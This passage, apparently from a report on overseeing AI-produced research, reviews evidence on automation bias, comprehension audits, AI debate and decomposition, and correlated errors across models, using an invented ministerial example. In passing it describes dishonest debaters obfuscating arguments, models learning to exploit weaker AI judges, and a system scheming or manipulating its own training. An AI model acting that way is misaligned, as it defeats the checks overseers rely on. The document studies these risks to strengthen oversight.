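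Both studies used short tasks and simple predictions rather than fluent, book-length advice from a language model. The closest recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's advice on six cases to 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on average. The others, whose advice had no planted errors, averaged 85%. These doctors could have worked out the answers themselves, but most ministers reading a technical report could not.

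People may also get worse at reviewing AI output as they get used to relying on AI. Spatola (2026), a social psychologist, describes his own experiments on this in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. People came to rely on AI more when it gave them direct answers than when it helped them think a problem through, and they then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He does not give the size of the effect. He is concerned that many rules for public-sector AI require a person to review its output without any check that the person is still able to.

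Experts who build AI systems report the same habit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he now barely looks at raw code. Academics do not always check AI's answers either. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers use AI for their own work. None of those who used Google's Gemini clicked its button for double-checking an answer. The sample is too small to give a reliable percentage, but the participants were doing real tasks and did not know the study was about checking.

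### Rejecting advice that is better than one's own

People can also trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that national security professionals gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

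A trial with GPT-4 shows how much accuracy people can lose this way. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some of the gap comes from skill in prompting rather than distrust, because the researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4 and the doctors had to write their own.

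*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to fall short of the better of the two when the task was to make a decision, with better results when the task was to create something. It also tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of how good current systems are. If anything, the finding about tasks where the AI was better has become more important, because AI now does better than people at many more tasks.

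An invented example shows why. An official answers 100 yes-or-no questions with AI advice. She follows 85% of the correct advice and rejects half of the wrong advice. After her department warns her about AI errors, she follows only 75% of the correct advice but rejects 70% of the wrong advice. The table gives the number of questions she gets right.

| | AI right on 80 of 100 | AI right on 60 of 100 |
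|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 60 |
| Official before the warning | 78 | 71 |
| Official after the warning | 74 | 73 |

The warning makes her better at catching errors in both cases, but with the better system it makes her answers worse, because she also rejects more good advice. A department should count how often its officials overrule correct advice as well as how many AI errors they catch, because the second count alone would make the warning look like a success. How much each mistake matters depends on the decision. Buying useless filters wastes money that the department can do without, but wrongly approving a vaccine could kill people, so it would be worth rejecting a lot of good advice to avoid one bad approval.

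### Do the usual remedies work?

The most popular remedy is to have the system explain its output. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians. Without AI advice, they diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw an image showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another study in which explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they were given, even though the explanations contained errors.

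Explanations can help if checking them takes less effort than doing the task. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that reached this conclusion, and adds that people also need a reason to check. Anyone can follow a marked route through a maze to see whether it hits a wall, but most of the filter analysis cannot be checked so easily. The explanation "the system used contact-tracing records" gives the minister nothing to check, whereas "we left out 500 of 1,000 infections because nobody could trace them" identifies a specific weakness.

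Training has a mixed record. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), another flight-simulation study by Skitka and colleagues, found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The doctors in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training and still scored lower when the advice was wrong, but the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it. The 2000 study also found that crews of two made as many errors of both kinds as individuals did, which should worry any department that relies on a second person to sign off work.

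Warnings seem to work better when they concern a particular answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more answers right. Impersonal wording ("it's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. Expressing uncertainty only helps if the system does it when its answers are likely to be wrong, since hedging on correct answers will make people less likely to accept them.

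Another remedy is for people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of slowing people down, using 199 participants. Those who were slowed down relied less on wrong advice than those who just saw the AI's answer with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A more recent trial by Everett and colleagues, *From Tool to Teammate*, suggests that the order matters less. Seventy clinicians worked on diagnoses with an AI system that compared its own opinion with theirs. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinicians did, a difference that could be due to chance. The score with conventional resources was 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%.

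So the minister should not expect much greater accuracy from asking her epidemiologists for estimates before they read the analysis. Asking would still be worthwhile, because those estimates would be independent of the AI system's. If three experts write down figures between 5% and 10%, then all endorse 24% after reading the analysis, she can ask each of them what changed their mind.

Accountability looks more promising, but the evidence is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues as showing that people check more when they feel accountable. A fuller account, *Automation Bias* (1998), describes 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. In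 *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. The effect probably depends on what people must answer for, since an official who will have to justify a late decision has a reason to skip the checks.

### Testing whether people understand the work

None of these remedies establishes whether the people who approve a result understand it. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test this at AI companies, where AI systems now do much of the research. Independent specialists would work inside a company for months and examine the people who approve results.

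The auditors choose pieces of work, such as experiments or changes to how the company trains a model. They pick some at random and others because there are signs that nobody has read the code. After studying a piece of work, they call in the team responsible at short notice, so the team can't cram. The meeting might last 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam. The team may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to come up with answers. They must explain what the work does, why they designed it as they did, what they tried along the way and how it fails.

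At least one person on the team has to be able to answer questions about every important aspect of the work. The auditors expect a thorough grasp of the design, the code and the process, and a good familiarity with the findings. Nobody has to explain what goes on inside an AI model, since no one in the industry can. The team passes, passes with conditions or fails. After a failure, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work until the team has learned what it was missing. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. A failure should not count against anyone in a performance review, or people would have a reason to hide what they don't know.

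If a share f of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 25% of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. Both figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If rehearsed answers fool them half the time, the 25% case takes 35 audits instead of 17. Auditors also can't tell much from one failure about how common failures are, because even at a company where only 5% of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one.

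So far the audits are only a proposal, though Bodkin and colleagues do have evidence for the problem. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average. Neither finding shows that audits would improve understanding, or that better understanding would reduce mistakes.

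People can also understand a theory that is wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists could have passed an oral examination on the aether, which does not exist. An audit can show that someone has followed the reasoning and could spot a problem, but it cannot show that there isn't one. The minister could still easily use the same test by asking the officials who commissioned the filter analysis to explain, without AI help, where the 60% comes from. If none of them mentions the 500 untraced infections, nobody in her department has understood the most important number in the report.

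STOC has already put a similar idea into practice by requiring every submission to its 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Its committee of 99 researchers adopted this rule because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and because the committee wants speakers who can answer basic questions. STOC also requires that named human authors take responsibility for the work, that every paper be posted publicly, and that authors disclose any substantive use of AI.

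According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author. AI may help with the slides, but a person has to give the talk. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching a 20-minute video for every paper on the list would take 555 hours, or more than five hours per committee member if split evenly.

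A recorded talk is a weaker test than an audit because nobody can ask a follow-up question, and an author can rehearse an AI-written script until it sounds natural. A brilliant author who speaks badly may also lose a place to a fluent one who understands less, even though AI has made fluency easier to produce. STOC calls its rules experiments, but every paper needs a video, so there will be no comparison group without one. STOC will not announce its decisions until 1 February 2027. It could learn more by also questioning a random sample of authors live and checking whether those who gave good talks can answer.

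## Using AI systems to check AI research

The minister could also ask a second AI system to check the filter analysis. It could read all 140 pages, the script and the logs within minutes, and reread them after every revision. But she would then have two AI-produced documents to judge instead of one.

Researchers who work on scalable oversight look for ways for AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. They hope that judging a criticism is easier than judging the whole work. Few officials could find the weakness in the contact-tracing calculation themselves, but if an AI reviewer points out that the calculation ignores 500 of the 1,000 infections, any official can check this against the table.

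### A critic that lists flaws

In the simplest procedure, one AI system does the research, a second (the critic) lists the flaws it finds, and a person decides which are real. Suppose an epidemiologist working alone notices 30% of the serious mistakes in such research, and a critic lists 60% of them, independently of what she notices. If she recognises every real flaw on the list, the two of them catch 72% (1 − 0.7 × 0.4). If she wrongly dismisses a quarter of the real flaws that only the critic found, they catch about 62%, which is about twice what she catches alone.

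The 60% is invented, but there is some evidence that AI critics find real flaws in open-ended research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars. The papers' human authors reviewed the agents' manuscripts and rejected both. The agents had already obtained AI reviews of their drafts that raised many of the same issues, but they mostly responded by adding caveats and carried on with unpromising ideas. Two papers are too few to estimate how often critics succeed, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written the manuscripts. Still, the minister should make sure that a person decides what happens after a critic finds a serious flaw.

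A short list of flaws from an AI critic may mean either that the analysis is good or that the critic is poor. In an old chemistry example from Ding and colleagues, GPT-4 could not reliably tell its own correct results from flawed ones. Newer models are probably much better at this, but a department would have to plant errors to find out how much better. A long list will include some false alarms, and an official who cannot recognise them needs somebody to take responsibility for the analysis.

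### Debating one policy claim

Debate is one way to use AI systems to check AI research. Two systems take opposite sides, each attacks the other's case, and a judge decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In the version most relevant here, the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until they reach something the judge can check.

For example, the claim might be that filters would prevent about a quarter of infections among pupils. The defender splits it into two parts: filters prevent 40% of classroom infections, and 60% of infections happen in classrooms. The opponent disputes only the 60%, because nobody could trace half of the infections. The defender replies that the untraced infections probably happened in much the same places as the traced ones. The opponent objects that classroom infections were easier to identify, because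 tracers had a register for every classroom but no passenger lists for the school buses. The defender says that the bus company did supply lists. The opponent answers that it only started on 1 March, after the tracers had closed most of their cases.

An official can now settle the dispute by finding the bus company's first email and looking at the date. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about a large piece of software, which ends with the judge checking which version of a library is in use. In both cases, the judge can ignore nearly all of the original work.

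If the opponent is right about the date, the 60% figure loses its support, though the debate does not establish the true share. If the defender is right, the analysis has survived one attack. That counts for more when the opponent is strong, because only a strong opponent can be relied on to attack the weakest point. Here the opponent did not challenge the 40% figure, although the study behind it gave a range from 15% to 60%.

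### Splitting a question into smaller ones

A third procedure, decomposition, does without the contest. An AI system or a person splits a question into smaller ones, different people or systems answer them separately, and somebody combines the answers. For the filters, the smaller questions might be:

- How much do filters reduce infections in classrooms?
- What share of infections happen in classrooms?
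- How much of the time will schools keep the filters switched on?
- How many pupils who avoid infection in class will catch the virus elsewhere that winter?

A ventilation engineer could answer the first question and head teachers the third, without reading the 140 pages. Somebody also has to check that the list of questions is complete. The AI system's calculation used only the answers to the first two, so its conclusion could be badly wrong even if the 40% and the 60% are both right. If schools run the filters 80% of the time, and a fifth of the pupils whom the filters protect catch the virus elsewhere, the 24% falls to about 15% (24% × 0.8 × 0.8).

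### What the theory promises

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with the right rules, a judge with little computing power can watch two powerful debaters and correctly decide problems far too complex for her to solve. For example, a defender might split a million-step argument into ten parts. The opponent challenges one part, the defender splits it into ten more, and so on, until after six rounds the judge has a single step to check. If the argument is unsound, at least one part is false in every round, so an opponent who always picks a false part will end on a false step. The opponent can't do this to a sound argument, because it has no false steps.

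Debate works only if the opponent can tell which part of an argument is false. The 2018 proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the false part. In practice, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the flaw, even when both know there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and note that it arose spontaneously in experiments reported in 2020.

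Suppose, for example, that a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but may be unable to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and claims separately that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The honest debater knows this but not which one, and a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A critic of the filter analysis could be in the same position if the forecast rested on 1,000 small assumptions and clearly contradicted last winter's figures.

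Prover–estimator debate gives the opponent an easier job. The prover still splits up the claim, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then pick a part and argue that its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example, the estimator can give every part a 99.9% probability of being true. A prover who does not know where the factor lies cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong. Yet a 0.1% chance of error in each of 1,000 parts means one false part on average, which is enough to defeat the claim that all 1,000 are true.

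Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computing. But the procedure also rejects some correct arguments. If the number really were prime, the 1,000-part argument would be valid but still lose, because such tiny doubts about each part are enough to defeat it. An honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Some true claims may have no stable argument that the prover can find efficiently.

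That seems a reasonable trade-off for most policy questions. A forecast that holds only if a thousand rough estimates are all nearly perfect should not persuade a minister. An early version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of the early debate experiments. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. All of the debaters in these studies were far weaker than current models.

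Two later studies used human judges to compare debate with a single AI adviser. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to quote, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

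Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements, one per person, about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know much about, such as mirror life. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their advantage was that they knew more than the judges, not that they had a secret text. Each made three arguments of up to 100 words. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, which is why some groups started below the 50% accuracy that guessing would give.

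| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies, but the single adviser did not. Among Rahman's judges with mainstream views, debate also turned a correct answer into a wrong one less often, in 9% of sessions compared with 23% for the adviser.

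But the comparison puts the adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results show that judges were correct in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. By a rough calculation from those rates, an adviser that is right about 70% of the time would leave people as accurate as the debates did, and a more reliable one would leave them more accurate. So the minister would gain most from a debate when she cannot tell how reliable her AI system is, which is usually the case.

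Final accuracy in the 2026 study was also low, with judges who had watched a debate right 57.6% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. With only about 100 people in each condition, the gap between this and the adviser's 48.8% could be due to chance. Accuracy was higher when Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing. A department that tries debate should therefore have several officials judge it separately and then combine their verdicts.

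Debate may also work less well as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who measured how often a weaker AI system could successfully oversee a stronger one in four games. For a given gap in skill, debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the gap widened. This matters for ministers because their skills are not improving as quickly as those of AI systems.

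### AI systems as judges

The evidence is mixed on whether weaker but trusted AI models can judge debates in place of people, who can each judge only a few a day. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges with human-like profiles scored 78.5%, better than the human judges. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and nobody can predict from these results which new models will judge well, so a department would have to test the one it plans to use.

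AI models can also game AI judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which developers trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another experiment that year, however, models trained through debate cheated less than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

### Can models tell good research from bad?

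Every question in these experiments had a known answer, but research often involves questions without one, such as which of two projects a laboratory should fund. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used Anthropic's benchmark of 92 pairs of research proposals to test whether AI models make such choices the way experienced researchers do.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals for experiments in AI safety. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues went through the transcripts to find out why. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 23% they disagreed about what would work, and in 21% they disagreed about how to weigh importance,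 novelty and feasibility.

The benchmark keeps a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. Other researchers' scores match the labels an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other person had scored both proposals.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The others were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

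Some of the models' mistakes have little to do with scientific judgement and look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong also objected that the test restricted both sides too much, since people spent about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 apparently could not search the web.

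Agreement with these labels shows whether a model could stand in for an experienced researcher giving quick feedback, but not whether it picks the better research, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. The benchmark also leaves out close calls, so the 77% overstates how well researchers agree on ordinary choices.

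Comparing judgements with what happens later avoids some of this. *rTaste* (2026) gives AI agents a new paper and has them propose five cheap experiments, predict the outcomes and choose the best experiment. About three in five of the larger models' proposals were reasonable, but the agents were worse at judging their proposals than at making them. Teams of agents did no better on average than a single agent. Three AI models audited the results, so the study still depends partly on the ability it is meant to measure.

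### Small questions that still need judgement

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of scalable oversight can handle hard-to-supervise tasks. Both debate and decomposition assume that a person can answer each small question correctly, but some small questions need the same kind of judgement as the large one. They give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether a more advanced model is scheming. Similarly, the minister might have to decide how relevant a study of one virus in another country's schools is to a different virus now spreading in her own country's schools. She can't settle that by looking at an email or a table, so if a debate narrows to this question, she has no way to check either system's answer.

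A dishonest debater could steer the debate towards such questions. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that a judge's systematic errors can let the dishonest side win.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting up a question still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true of alignment research. When the conclusion needs every part to be right, the parts have to be much easier. Suppose officials judge whole analyses correctly 70% of the time, and an AI system splits one into ten questions, all of which they must get right. If their errors are independent, they need to answer each question correctly about 96.5% of the time to match the original 70%. At 90% per question, they would get all ten right only 35% of the time. They can be less accurate on each question if a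 mistake on one only shifts the final estimate slightly, as with the 40% and the 60%. Bowkis and colleagues add that nobody has a satisfactory way to combine answers whose errors are related.

They suggest testing these procedures on questions that are hard for laypeople but that experts can answer. Before the minister relies on a debate, her scientists could choose 40 old public health questions whose answers they know, and her officials could judge half of them alone and half after watching two AI systems debate. She should look separately at the debates that ended in a judgement about relevance, because her officials may do no better than chance on those even if they do well when there is a date to look up.

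## When several analyses agree

Suppose the minister orders nine more AI-produced analyses of the school filters, and all ten recommend buying them. By Goldman's arithmetic, ten independent sources would be very strong evidence, while nine copies of the first would add nothing. Her ten analyses will probably fall in between, because they will share some mistakes but not all.

Statisticians measure how far sources err together by the correlation r between their errors. It is 0 if an error in one analysis makes errors in the others no more likely, and 1 if they always go wrong together. For n analyses with an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent judgements is

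n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten analyses with r = 0.5 count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. The formula comes from the way averaging reduces error. If each estimate has variance v (its average squared error), the average of n estimates has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies this result to votes among AI agents. If each filter analysis is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of ten independent ones is typically off by about 3, but the average of ten with r = 0.5 is off by about 7. Ordering more analyses soon stops helping because the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 when r = 0.5.

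### Ten reassuring reports

The head of an AI laboratory has ten reports on a new system, and each concludes that it is safe. Each report had a 0.9 probability of reaching that conclusion if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is not, so the conclusion is three times as likely if the system is safe. If the reports are independent, all ten reaching it is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely if the system is safe.

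Now add a 10% chance that all ten rely on a wrong assumption, for example that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In that case every report would look reassuring whether or not the system was safe. The chance of getting ten reassuring reports is then:

- if the system is safe: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.414
- if it is unsafe: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.100

The ratio falls to about 4 to 1, so someone who began at even odds should be about 81% confident that the system is safe, instead of 99.998%. Even a 1% chance of a wrong shared assumption would cut the ratio to about 35 to 1.

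More reports of the same kind would not fix this. An unsafe system would still get only reassuring reports at least 10% of the time, so the ratio can never exceed 10 to 1. In this example it peaks at about 6 to 1 with four reports and then declines, because even a safe system should cause an occasional false alarm. A hundred unanimous reports would be almost worthless. If nine of the ten reports found the system safe and one did not, the ratio would be about 2,800 to 1, because the dissenting report would prove that the assumption had not suppressed every alarm. Real cases are seldom this simple, since a wrong assumption might let some alarms through. Even so, the laboratory head should ask what would have made any of the ten reports reach a different conclusion.

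### Why separate analyses share mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to the AI agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Ten copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so they share its errors about ventilation. Models from different companies have different weights but learn from much of the same text. Developers may also train several systems against one reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output, and those systems can all pick up its biases. The research method can also cause shared errors. If all ten filter analyses use the contact-tracing records and ignore the 500 untraced infections, they will all be wrong for the same reason. If the same three epidemiologists review all ten, their blind spots will affect every review.

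Keeping the analysts apart does not solve the problem. Engineers once hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of their outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote an anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with the others. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the main trial of one million tests.

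Each program was very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. Roughly half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the teams worked would do little to prevent shared failures.

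The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, but AI agents produce much the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated it with 48 AI-written programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, though with independent failures the group average would have been below one.

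Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If the minister's question doesn't define "infections", all ten of her analyses may use the same measure.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Several studies make it possible to estimate r. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to find software that matters for encryption. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions. *FinGREAT* (2026) had newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, classify 483 passages from financial documents.

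| Study | Models compared | Correlation r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *FinGREAT* (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 2 | 0.75 | 1.1 |

The effective numbers for forecasting and for *FinGREAT* are calculated from the published figures. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each made 35 mistakes and shared 27 of them, when they would have shared about three if their errors were independent. Some of the passages they both got wrong may be ambiguous. Forecasters also unavoidably share some error, because a surprising event makes nearly all of them wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, so three people would count as about two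 independent forecasters.

Kohli's nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the expected share would be about 0.02%. Panels of ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, though this comparison favours people, since their majority defined the right answer.

Taking a vote may give worse answers than relying on the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one. However, a department can only pick the best model if it has tested the candidates on questions with known answers.

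### Does the overlap grow as models improve?

Two large studies from 2025 found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. The overlap was greater between models from the same company. It was also greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

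In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for accuracy. The difficulty of the questions explained little of it. They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. If a department uses one AI system to review another's research, the reviewer may therefore approve the work because it makes the same mistake. A debate between two such systems has the same weakness, because neither will challenge an error that both make.

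The newer evidence is mixed on whether the trend, which was clear among the models of 2025, has continued. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models' deviations were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.12), while those of the weaker models were closely correlated (r = 0.90). In *FinGREAT*, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared 63% of the mistakes that either made, but two smaller open models from different companies shared 58%. Either way, better models make fewer mistakes, so the number of shared mistakes can fall even as they make up a larger proportion of all mistakes. The minister gains from using a better model, but she may learn less when a second one agrees with it.

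### Sound papers and a false conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues consider a company that uses its current AI system to study whether the next one is safe. The research must produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing an aim of its own. If the assessment is good enough, the company releases the new system, which then helps to assess its own successor.

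AI agents might write ten papers, each with evidence that the new system is not scheming and an honest account of its uncertainty, but all based on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, the theory that training mainly selects a character for the system to play. Reviewers could check each paper and rightly approve it, but anyone who then combined the ten as if they were independent would be far too confident that the system is safe.

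A larger body of research can contain more such connections, and comparing papers in pairs will not always find them. Suppose reports A and B are each wrong half the time, independently, and C is wrong whenever exactly one of them is. Any two of the three look independent, so r is 0 and the formula gives a count of three judgements. Yet the majority is wrong three times in four, compared with half the time for three fully independent reports. Connections can also appear suddenly. If the new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become wrong at the same time.

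The argument is mathematically sound, but nobody has measured how often safety papers share an unnoticed wrong assumption. The claim that AI-written research is more correlated than human research also rests on indirect evidence, such as Kohli's sentence judgements. Bowkis and colleagues do not need that claim to establish the basic danger, because people share assumptions too.

### Making agreement worth more

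Using models from different developers is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't help much. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between models was about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different ones, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Giving more weight to the more accurate models barely improved the panel's answers.

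It may be better to choose models by how differently they behave. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Texts that share patterns compress better together. Across ten unrelated benchmarks, the most different pairs showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, after allowing for how tempting each wrong answer was. Similarity of meaning did not predict this agreement. However, the overall relationship was weak, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether a panel chosen this way gives better answers.

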